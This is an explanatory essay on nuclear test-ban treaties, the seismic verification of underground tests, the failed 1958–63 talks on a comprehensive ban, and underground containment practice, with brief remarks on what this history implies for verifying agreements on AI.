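# Nuclear test bans, underground testing and seismic verification, and what they imply for agreements on AI

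## Nuclear tests, test-ban treaties and seismic waves

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear device behaves. States have set off more than 2,000 since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Robert Floyd gave these figures to the UN General Assembly in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. He heads the CTBTO, the Vienna organization that prepares for a complete ban on testing.

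Early nuclear tests took place mostly in the open air. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended such tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where most later tests took place. An underground explosion shakes the rock around it, so watching for these tests became mainly the work of seismologists, the scientists who study earthquakes.

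### Why states test, and why people wanted them to stop

Designers test nuclear weapons because their calculations don't tell them enough. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who called testing "a process intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". Even the yield, the energy that an explosion releases, could surprise the people who built the device. Yield is measured as the number of tonnes or kilotons (kt) of TNT, a chemical explosive, that would release the same energy. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb named BRAVO at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 8,000 kt and got about 15,000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. Twenty years later, American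 and Soviet negotiators still had to allow for the difficulty of predicting a test's yield precisely.

The public argument about fallout also took hold after BRAVO. Fallout is radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air and that later settles, sometimes very far away. BRAVO's fallout spread over a much larger area than anyone had estimated. It reached the people of a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one crew member died. Later that year, debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. Physicians and biologists who had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki warned that tests were spreading a genetic hazard around the world, which would grow worse as doses added up. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted weapons development, answered that cigarettes would shorten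 lives far more.

Richards and Zavales call fallout the first rationale for a test ban. It is a strong reason to stop testing in the open air but a rather weak one to stop testing altogether. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, tried to separate the issue of fallout from that of testing by talking of a hydrogen bomb that would be 95% "clean", though only a very powerful device exploded very high up could have come near that figure. Burying the device worked better. On September 19, 1957, the United States fired RAINIER, a 1.7 kt device, under the Nevada Test Site, and for the first time all the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion stayed in the ground. The testers also had practical reasons to like burial. Gerald Johnson, who ran Livermore's test program, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would carry the fallout somewhere acceptable.

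When the talks of 1958 to 1963 failed to produce a complete ban, governments could still limit fallout, and they did so in the 1963 treaty. In the preamble, the parties seek an end to all nuclear weapon tests "for all time" and an end to radioactive contamination, but the binding articles serve mainly the second aim. They forbid an underground explosion if its debris spreads outside the borders of the state that conducted it, but they do not restrict underground tests whose debris stays within those borders.

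### The four treaties

Three more agreements followed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 is open to every state. In the table, "national technical means" refers to monitoring that a state does without the other side's help.

| Treaty | What it bans | What it leaves open | How states check it | In force? |
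|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water; underground ones whose debris crosses a border | Underground tests of any yield, if the debris stays inside the country | National technical means | Yes, since October 10, 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kt | Weapon tests up to 150 kt, at designated sites | National technical means and exchanged data; under the 1990 protocol also inspections and yield measurements on the spot | Yes, since December 11, 1990 |
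| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | Single peaceful explosions above 150 kt; groups above 1,500 kt in total | Smaller peaceful explosions, away from the weapon test sites | National technical means, exchanged data, access to the site | Yes, since December 11, 1990 |
| CTBT (1996) | All nuclear explosions, whatever their size, place or purpose | Experiments with no nuclear yield | A worldwide monitoring network, a data center and on-site inspections | No |

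The 150 kt limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it still restricted testing. Both countries had conducted many larger tests in the 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' overview *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Neither country ratified the treaty for years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit.

The 1976 treaty closed a loophole in the one before it. In the 1970s governments still took seriously the idea of using nuclear explosions for engineering, and the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* states that a peaceful device and a weapon involve essentially the same technology. Without a second agreement, either side could have tested a 300 kt bomb and claimed the explosion was for excavation. The two governments therefore put the same cap on individual peaceful explosions and agreed that testing a new explosive does not count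 as a peaceful use.

The CTBT is about 50 times as long as the 1963 treaty, according to the National Academies' *Introduction* to a 1997 study of monitoring research, and most of the extra text concerns verification. The parties to the 1963 treaty could do without such detailed provisions because each trusted its own instruments to detect an explosion in the air, in space or in the sea. The CTBT has not yet taken effect because 44 named states must all ratify it first, as the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty* explains, and nine of them have not. The monitoring network is already running, but nobody can demand an inspection under the treaty until it takes effect.

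### Seismic waves and magnitude

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions at once. The push travels through the Earth's interior as a P-wave, a pulse of compression like a sound wave in air. The P stands for *primus*, "first", because this wave reaches a distant station before any other. The S-wave follows, shearing the rock sideways, at right angles to the direction of travel. Surface waves are slower still, have a low frequency, and spread along the Earth's surface instead of through its interior. One event therefore leaves a series of wiggles on a seismometer's record, and seismologists get much of their information from comparing its parts.

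Earthquakes and explosions produce different seismic waves because they start differently. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technical matters, explains that an exploding device presses evenly on the walls of the cavity it creates. This makes it a concentrated source of P-waves, about equally strong in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of the crust slip past each other, and every part of the fault that ruptures gives off S-waves. In practice, the difference can be harder to see, because waves that travel through the crust also reverberate there and may have lost much of the imprint of their source by the time they reach an instrument.

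Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale where each additional unit means ten times the amplitude of ground motion. They calculate body-wave magnitude (mb) from P-waves and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from surface waves, and the two can differ for the same event.

According to the National Academies, a 1 kt explosion packed tightly in rock has a magnitude of about 3.8 to 4.5, depending on the surroundings, and the largest Soviet tests under the 150 kt limit had magnitudes of about 6.1. They also report that a 150 kt explosion makes waves only about 50 times as large as a 1 kt explosion does. A factor of 50 in amplitude is 1.7 units of magnitude, which would put a 1 kt explosion at 4.4, within the reported range. That range spans 0.7 units, so the same yield can produce waves that differ in amplitude by a factor of five in different settings. Magnitude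 measures shaking, and nobody can convert it to kilotons without knowing something about the rock.

### What a monitor has to find out

A government or agency watching for tests has five questions to answer, and they come in a natural order.

1. *Did something happen?* The ground is never still. Wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic all move it, and analysts must pick a signal out of that noise.
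2. *Where?* Analysts work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event, then use the arrival times to find its source. This alone settles a great deal. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in too unlikely a place to be nuclear tests, according to the *Executive Summary*.
3. *Was it an explosion?* RAINIER's seismic waves were no larger than those of about ten earthquakes a day around the world.
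4. *Was it nuclear?* A large chemical blast in a mine pushes on the rock in much the same way as a bomb does. Proof usually has to come from radioactive material.
5. *How large was it?* This means getting from the magnitude to the yield.

How much each question matters depends on the treaty. Under the 150 kt limit, the dispute was about yield, and the first four questions gave little trouble because tests near the limit took place at known sites and were detected by instruments all over the world. Under a complete ban, an explosion of any yield is a violation, so its size hardly matters in law. But monitors have to look for very small explosions, whose signals are faint and have to be distinguished from those of far more earthquakes and mine blasts. No network can detect explosions of every size. The National Academies note that a nuclear explosion can have the force of a few pounds of TNT,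 which standard methods would miss. Somebody therefore has to decide how much uncertainty is tolerable, because that can't be determined from seismology.

At least in the early decades, the United States did much of this work to learn about the weapons other countries were developing, rather than to catch violators. The foreign underground tests it monitored were legal.

### Three things people mean by "evading" a ban

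A state can lawfully get round a test ban by moving its tests to an environment that the treaty permits, and most underground testing was of this kind. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the 1963 treaty, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain weapons development, at least by the superpowers. The parties had agreed to allow underground tests, and France and China, which also tested underground, had not signed the treaty.

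A state can also break a treaty's terms even with a test it conducts openly, for example by exceeding 150 kt or letting debris from an underground test drift over a border. The two sides then dispute a measurement, or whether the breach was deliberate. American and Soviet negotiators expected such cases. According to FAS, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150 kt limit in a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

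A state can also hide a forbidden test, counting on nobody being able to show that it took place. It might fire the device in a large cavity to muffle the seismic waves (which seismologists call decoupling), time the shot to coincide with an earthquake, or pass it off as a mine blast. In February 2026, the United States accused China of hiding a test on June 22, 2020. China called the charge groundless. Documents in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) show that the CTBTO's network recorded two very small events that day, too weak to identify with confidence from its data alone.

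A wider treaty deals with the first of these acts, clearer terms and better measurement with many cases of the second, and better detection with the third. The 1,500 tests are good evidence of what states do when a treaty leaves them a legal alternative, but very weak evidence of how often states cheat.

People who debate agreements on AI cite this history because they face a similar problem of how to check a rival's work without seeing all of it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) opens with the 1963 dispute over inspections and calls it required study for anyone designing verifiable limits on advanced AI. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI.

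## Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom tried for five years to negotiate a complete ban, but failed because they couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests. Much of the argument was about what seismologists could do. When scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to detect such tests, they had records of only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt RAINIER shot of September 1957.

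The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no farther than 400 km away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording made in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record contains many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Someone who did not already know when RAINIER went off would have had little reason to single out its signal.

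American advisers had nevertheless drawn conclusions from it. In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that stations on Soviet soil, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as 1 or 2 kilotons. Richards and Zavales put the number of stations at 24 in the USSR. The summary sent to the president's National Security Council lists about 70 in the USSR and China together, and excludes some small underground tests from the claim that explosions could be detected.

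### The Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower had proposed the Geneva meeting, which became known as the Conference of Experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. He had a point, since somebody had to decide how small an explosion the network should be able to detect. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, found that nobody in Washington made that decision. The secretary of state told the American scientists to treat the conference as "a purely scientific technical job". The Soviet delegation, by contrast, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

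The delegates accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was the direction of the ground's "first motion". The first P-wave from an explosion should push the ground up at every station, while the first from an earthquake should pull it down at some. An analyst has to see clearly which way the trace starts to move, and the Western scientists wanted a clear reading from five stations. Small explosions give clear readings only at short range, so the number of stations needed rises steeply as the yield to be identified falls.

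| Proposal | Control posts | Claimed ability to identify underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, 5% of explosions of 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt |
| American calculation | About 650 | 90% of explosions of 1 kt |
| British compromise | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | About 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5 kt explosion, but few of those equivalent to 1 kt |

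The Soviet scientists had spaced their posts to detect the sound of explosions in the air, and they wanted ordinary earthquake stations to fill the gaps in detecting underground ones. The Western side objected that anyone running such a station could swap a few wires and make an upward motion register as a downward one. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, had produced the figure of 650 posts. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, made clear that his government would not accept a network that large. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then presented the compromise. According to Jacobson and Stein, the leading American delegate, James Fisk, tried desperately to learn from Washington whether the risks of the compromise were acceptable. He got no answer, and the experts recommended the compromise network anyway.

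The Soviet delegates made substantial concessions to reach this agreement. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA later declassified, reports that they calculated 130 posts for the 5 kt standard and then accepted the Western number. That meant 15 to 20 posts inside the USSR, each with a staff of 30 or more. They also accepted that inspectors might visit the sites of unexplained events. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted to test in secret while the West refrained from testing, but all the Western delegates Scoville spoke to about it had changed their minds. The Soviet side had also pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as 1 kt, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to request. This is decent evidence of Soviet intentions in the summer of 1958, but weaker evidence of what Moscow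 would tolerate once specific inspections were being arranged.

The experts expected their network to leave between 20 and 100 events a year unidentified at the 5 kt level. They did not settle who would decide which of these events to inspect. The Western governments wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet government wanted a commission to decide each case separately, with every member able to veto an inspection.

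### Two more explosions in Nevada

On August 22, 1958, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on October 31 and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. The three powers used the remaining weeks to test as much as they could. The American series in Nevada, HARDTACK II, included eight underground explosions. Two of them, LOGAN (5 kt) and BLANCA (19 kt), produced seismic records good enough to check the Geneva estimates.

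The records suggested that analysts had overestimated RAINIER's magnitude. They had calculated a magnitude of 4.25 by averaging readings from seven stations fairly near the test site, but LOGAN and BLANCA showed that these stations read unusually high. The analysts had also ignored three stations within the same distance that had not recorded RAINIER. The corrected magnitude was 4.06. The new data also showed that a first motion had to be three times as high as the background noise, not twice as high as the experts had assumed, for its direction to be read reliably. In January 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would identify 90% of events only from about 20 kt upward, instead of 5 kt. Keeping the 5 kt standard would require far more posts.

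The correction to RAINIER's magnitude was 0.19 units, smaller than the 0.4 margin of error on both the old and new figures. The scientists who first briefed the Western diplomats considered the change to be within experimental error. Eisenhower's science advisers still endorsed the new conclusions, though some later felt they had acted too hastily.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told a Senate subcommittee that he estimated from the data that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, including 100 to 500 in the USSR and China. (Jacobson and Stein give 600 instead of 500.) No government would admit inspectors hundreds of times a year to check them. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number for the two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error through three of the quantities used in the estimate.

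| Input | Romney, 1959 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year, worldwide, of magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a network like the Geneva one detects reliably | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kt | About 10 kt in Nevada; about 2.5 kt at the main Soviet test site |

All three errors made monitoring look harder than it was. The last probably did the most harm, because it concerned the Soviet Union, the country everyone was worried about. By the later figures, a 5 kt explosion at the main Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 5.0, while the yield-magnitude relation Romney used gives about 4.4. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, so an explosion of magnitude 5.0 could be mistaken for only about a quarter as many earthquakes as one of 4.4.

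In fairness to Romney, the near-zero figure also depends on better ways of recognizing earthquakes, which seismologists developed too late to affect these negotiations. In 1959 the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear device underground, so nobody had a measurement from Soviet rock.

Soviet scientists challenged the American data, at first on the legalistic ground that the instruments in Nevada differed from the model specified at Geneva. Later they made a better argument, that the American averages understated the magnitudes of the LOGAN and BLANCA explosions because they included stations 1,000 to 2,000 km away, where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. Judging by what seismologists later learned about Nevada, the American magnitudes were indeed too low, but only by 0.1 or 0.2.

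A much larger correction was available in March 1960. Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and their government reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those of a 5 kt nuclear explosion under RAINIER's conditions. This strongly suggested that explosions in Soviet rock might shake the ground more than the same explosions in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, said he did not accept the Soviet statement because it came without confirming details. Richards and Zavales think the statement was about right. The Americans had some reason to want the details, but because they did not accept the statement, they went on judging Soviet explosions by Nevada's rock.

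Latter had meanwhile given the skeptics another argument, the theory of decoupling in a large cavity. According to the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, British and American scientists concluded that this "large hole" required re-examining the Geneva network. Washington also began funding seismology on a new scale after a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended the research program that became Project Vela.

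### A limit at magnitude 4.75

The United States proposed a partial ban because a complete one looked impossible to police. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km, which Khrushchev vehemently rejected. In February 1960 the Americans offered to also ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which they took to correspond to a yield of 19 or 20 kt. Inspectors would visit about 30% of the unidentified seismic events above that limit, or about twenty a year in the USSR.

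The Soviet reply in March accepted the limit but called for a moratorium on all smaller tests and left out the quota of inspections. Neither government understood that the limit would have restricted the Soviet weapons program far more than the American one. Magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kt in Nevada but to about 2.5 kt at the site in East Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing.

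The negotiators then turned to the control posts. The Americans wanted 21 in the USSR during the first phase, and the Soviet side offered 15. The Soviet side also wanted inspections to start only when that phase ended, probably after four years, while the West wanted them to start after two. These gaps look possible to close, but they were still open when John Kennedy won the presidency in November 1960. His negotiators came back in March 1961 with the same magnitude limit and the same proposal for twenty inspections, and the Soviet Union now offered three.

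All this time the three powers had refrained from testing, without a treaty or inspectors. On August 28, 1961, the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, offered to drop the magnitude limit in return for more control posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union ended its moratorium and began its most extensive series of tests so far, which included an October test with an estimated yield of 58 megatons.

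The Soviet government resumed testing openly and broke no treaty, so we can learn nothing about hidden tests from the episode. But it must have been preparing for some time. A second panel under Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research for the series had taken place during the moratorium. The American laboratories were far less ready. They had not even been allowed to buy cable, because that might have looked like preparation. After this, the Western governments refused to accept another unpoliced pause. "Once bitten, twice shy," a British delegate said in 1962, when the Soviet Union still wanted a moratorium on underground tests to accompany any partial ban.

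### Inspections and black boxes

In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer of inspections and took the position that each state could watch for tests with its own instruments. In March 1962 American officials still believed that underground monitoring needed international control, and the latest joint technical findings with the British gave them no reason to change their view, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*.

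A few months later they had some reason to reconsider, because the estimates of Soviet earthquakes turned out to rest on records from just two years, 1932 and 1936. With newer data, the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the estimate for those above 4.0 fell from 600 to 170. Some of these would be easy to identify. According to Jacobson and Stein, American experts had usually expected 60 to 100 *unidentified* events a year above 4.75 in the USSR, and they now expected 10 to 15. The 12 to 20 inspections the United States had been asking for would therefore have covered nearly every suspicious event above the limit, though American negotiators hadn't known this.

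By then, the United States had given up the limit and wanted to ban underground tests of every size. This added many weaker earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests, and Dean estimated that there would be 50 to 75 unidentified events a year. On August 27, 1962, the Western powers presented two draft treaties. One banned all tests and provided for inspections, along with control posts that each country would run itself under international supervision. The other banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and had no monitoring system. The Soviet Union rejected the complete ban because inspectors could spy, and the partial one because it "legalized" underground tests.

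The Cuban missile crisis, two months later, made both governments more eager to reach some agreement. A proposal that three American and three Russian scientists had made at a private meeting seemed to offer a way. They suggested placing sealed seismic stations, which would record automatically, in the country being monitored. Diplomats called these stations black boxes. The scientists argued that an international commission would need "very few" inspections if the host country could not tamper with the recordings. In December the Soviet Union offered three sites for the boxes and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace them.

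On December 19 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would also accept two or three inspections a year. Kennedy was delighted by the letter. In it, Khrushchev wrote that Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also spoken privately with Fedorov that autumn and suggested that Washington could lower its number if Moscow accepted a small one. Khrushchev later told an American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three inspections because he believed this would secure a treaty. When the Americans held out for eight to ten, he felt betrayed and thought he could not go back to his colleagues for more.

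Talks in Washington and New York in January 1963 brought the two sides closer on nearly everything except the numbers of black boxes and inspections. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise, and agreed on three sites for black boxes in each country. The Americans thought that seven boxes in the USSR might do, but the Soviet side would not go beyond three. The United States hinted that it might accept somewhat fewer than eight inspections a year if the arrangements were good enough. It wanted to settle how large an area the inspectors could search, who they would be and what they could do there. The Soviet negotiators refused to discuss any of this until the West had accepted two or three inspections. It's therefore a little misleading to say that a complete ban failed over five or six inspections a year, because the two governments had not agreed on what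 an inspection would involve.

### The deal of July 1963

Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. Opposition to a complete ban grew after the talks failed, and at hearings in March Romney testified that detonating a bomb in a cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if Moscow and Washington had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

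On July 2 Khrushchev announced that he would sign a partial ban, and for the first time he did not also ask for an underground moratorium. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and to settle for a partial one. The attempt at a complete ban was short. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and learned that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the negotiators took up the Western draft of the previous August, and on July 25 they initialed an almost identical treaty of five short articles. The text did not mention verification, even after five years of argument about control posts. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

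### Weak science or unwilling governments?

One explanation of this outcome is that the seismology wasn't good enough, and there is real evidence for this. In December 1961 the United States fired GNOME, a 3 kt device buried about 350 meters deep in New Mexican salt, and instruments as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. But the recordings placed it about 130 km down and outside the area that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet Union's proposed rules, so it would have passed as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct for such errors where they knew the local crust, but in much of the USSR they didn't. The American demands also followed the science to some extent, falling from 12–20 inspections to 8–10 after the earthquake counts came down.

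The limits of detection don't fully explain the treaty's scope, though, because it also bans tests in outer space and in lakes, where violations were hard to detect or prove. In 1962 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators that the United States had only "a very limited and unevaluated capability" to detect explosions in outer space. The first satellites designed to do so were not launched until the autumn of 1963. For tests in lakes, nobody could get proof without an inspection. Jacobson and Stein report that the Americans included inland waters because they had no wish to test in places such as Lake Michigan, and so might as well ask the Soviet Union to abstain too. But they wanted to keep testing underground. The US arms control agency listed being able to do so among the advantages of a partial ban, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff later made a vigorous underground program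 a condition of their support.

Other evidence also points to reluctance in Washington. Eisenhower's August 1958 offer to halt testing made any extension of the halt depend on progress in other arms control, a condition the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had insisted on. Jacobson and Stein add that officials who disliked a test ban found it convenient to demand an enormous inspection organization, because then they didn't have to attack the ban directly.

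The Soviet Union offered three inspections, then none, then two or three again, with no visible connection to any seismic finding. Its desire for secrecy explains these changes better. The physicist Patrick Blackett argued that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the West and relied on hiding them, so foreigners on its territory were a military danger. Many strategists disagreed with him. Jacobson and Stein are more cautious about Soviet motives, arguing that American terms were never generous enough to find out what Moscow would have accepted.

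Later events also count against the scientific explanation. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Yet governments took up a complete ban again only briefly in the late 1970s, and then not until 1994. So the evidence favors governments' unwillingness to agree to a complete ban as the main cause. Bad estimates still mattered, because they raised the number of inspections Washington felt it had to demand and gave opponents of a ban alarming figures to quote.

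Better estimates might not have produced a complete ban in 1963. If Romney had told the Senate in 1959 that almost no Soviet earthquake could be mistaken for a 5 kt explosion, two or three inspections a year might have seemed enough. But the dispute could easily have shifted to smaller explosions. Nitze told the senators in 1962 that a state could study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below 3 kt.

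## How states kept testing underground

The 1963 treaty allowed states to keep testing underground, but the value of these tests depended on whether engineers could keep the debris in the ground and still get their measurements out. They had done both in the 1957 RAINIER test, with a small device. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for members of the US Congress, describes the value of underground testing as a key uncertainty when the Senate debated the 1963 treaty.

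### Containing the explosion

More than 90% of the tests in Nevada took place at the bottom of a drill hole, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989). The holes were up to 3 m wide and from 180 m to more than 1.6 km deep, and crews needed six to eight weeks to drill each one. For the remaining tests, miners dug horizontal tunnels into a mesa. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) reports that Soviet testers used tunnels for about half of their 522 underground tests.

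After lowering the device down the hole, the crew fills the space above it with gravel and sand, with plugs of concrete or epoxy in between. This filling, called stemming, keeps the hole from becoming the easiest way out for the gas. The crew also has to stop gas from travelling along the 50 to 250 measuring cables that run through the stemming.

*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the 1989 study, describes what happens after the device detonates. Within a few hundredths of a second the explosion vaporizes the surrounding rock, and the hot gas pushes out a cavity. The cavity stops growing after a few tenths of a second, when its pressure has dropped to roughly the weight of the rock above. The shock wave has pushed the surrounding rock outward, and this rock now springs back and locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch, squeezing shut the cracks through which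 gas might escape. Most of the radioactive material ends up in molten rock that collects at the bottom and hardens. Over the next hours or days the gas cools until it can no longer hold up the roof. Rubble then falls in and the empty space moves upward, forming a "chimney". If the chimney reaches the surface, the ground sinks into a saucer-shaped crater.

Engineers could contain underground explosions long before they understood how containment worked. One early explanation was a "mystical magical membrane". They used a rule of thumb from the RAINIER test, which set the depth in feet at 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The first test at exactly that depth was BLANCA in 1958, and it vented radioactive material. By the 1980s the multiplier was 400, with a minimum depth of 600 feet. A 150-kiloton device was therefore buried about 2,100 feet (650 m) down, and a device with an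 eighth of that yield about half as deep.

Designers could learn a great deal from such a test. Cables carried measurements to trailers on the surface, and crews later drilled into the hardened melt for samples that showed how well the device had worked. Tunnel tests were mostly used to find out what a nuclear explosion does to military equipment. Engineers would put a missile nose cone or a satellite at the end of an airless pipe at least 300 m long. Radiation from the explosion reached the equipment at the speed of light. Heavy doors, the first closing within 0.03 seconds, then shut off the pipe before the debris could follow.

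Some experiments couldn't be done underground, such as the 1958 tests in which the United States exploded three devices about 480 km above the South Atlantic to study the effects on communications and missiles. Very large bombs were also hard to test underground. The biggest American underground test, CANNIKIN in 1971, had a yield of less than 5 megatons, and testers held it on an Alaskan island because the shaking would have done too much damage around Nevada.

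### How many tests, and how fast

*Environmental impacts of underground nuclear weapons testing* counts 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945. The United States conducted 1,030 of them, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210. Britain, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted the other 101. Adushkin and Leith count 742 Soviet tests, and Russian publications differ in how they categorize some of them.

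Underground testing after 1963 ran at about one test a week, much slower than in 1962, when the four nuclear powers of the time conducted a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. But 1962 was an exceptional year, coming just after the moratorium, so averages over the whole period give a fairer comparison. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the signing. It calls all of them atmospheric, but the American figure appears to include many early underground tests. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the following rates.

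| Country | Tests before the signing | Tests after it | Tests a year before, leaving out the moratorium | Tests a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 | About 700 | 22 | 24 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | About 520 | 20 | 19 |

Neither country slowed its testing much after 1963, but the Soviet figure for those years includes 122 explosions for engineering purposes. Without those, the Soviet rate falls to about 15 a year. Both governments kept many of these lawful tests secret from their own citizens. The United States left many unannounced, and the Soviet press began to report tests regularly only in 1987.

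### The four safeguards

In the United States, the underground program also had a political guarantee. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, worried that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and cause the country to let down its guard. They made their support conditional on four commitments, which became known as the Safeguards:

1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programs to improve American weapons;
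2. modern weapons laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists;
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty;
4. better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

Senators wanted to be sure the government would honor these conditions. The leaders of both parties in the Senate met with Kennedy, who gave them a letter of assurance on September 10, 1963. The Congressional Research Service credits the letter with winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and with him the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later.

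The Safeguards are not part of the treaty, and the Soviet Union had no say in them, but through the first one Washington committed itself to underground tests that the treaty only permitted. A later president who wanted fewer tests would have had to go back on the terms that had secured the votes for ratification. The commitment also outlasted the fear behind the third Safeguard, which covered readiness for atmospheric tests. President Ford reduced that readiness to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress stopped funding it in 1993. By contrast, when the Senate approved the 150 kt limit in 1990, it still asked for "effective and continuing" underground test programs.

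### Debris across the border

The treaty's only restriction on underground tests was that they must not spread debris outside the testing state's territory. The negotiators had not discussed what counted as debris. The United States took the word to cover gases as well as particles, while the Soviet Union took it to cover only particles. The Russian wording, which Adushkin and Leith translate as "radioactive fallout", may have encouraged the Soviet reading, since gases such as xenon don't settle on the ground. The difference mattered because gases are harder to contain. According to Russian statistics that Adushkin and Leith report, about half of the underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, released some gas into the air.

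The first dispute came in January 1965, after Soviet engineers fired a device 178 m under the bed of the Shagan river in Kazakhstan to make a reservoir. The explosion left a crater 415 m wide, and the US Air Force collected debris from it in the Far East. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and acknowledged that someone might have miscalculated the yield or the depth. Dobrynin replied that no debris had crossed the border. In the Russian statistics, this is the only Semipalatinsk test listed as having left identifiable fallout outside the country. It is hard to call that an accident, because an explosion that makes a crater inevitably throws out radioactive material.

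Containment was worse at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, where the rock held more water and in places carbonates, which turn into gas. Adushkin and Leith list 14 releases of about 1,000 curies or more from 42 underground tests there. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity. A 1 kt explosion above ground leaves about 10 million curies after 12 hours.) A test of about 1.2 megatons in October 1966 released 10 million curies. When American officials protested about this and a later test, Dobrynin asked them to stop making such inquiries, saying they could be used to undermine the treaty.

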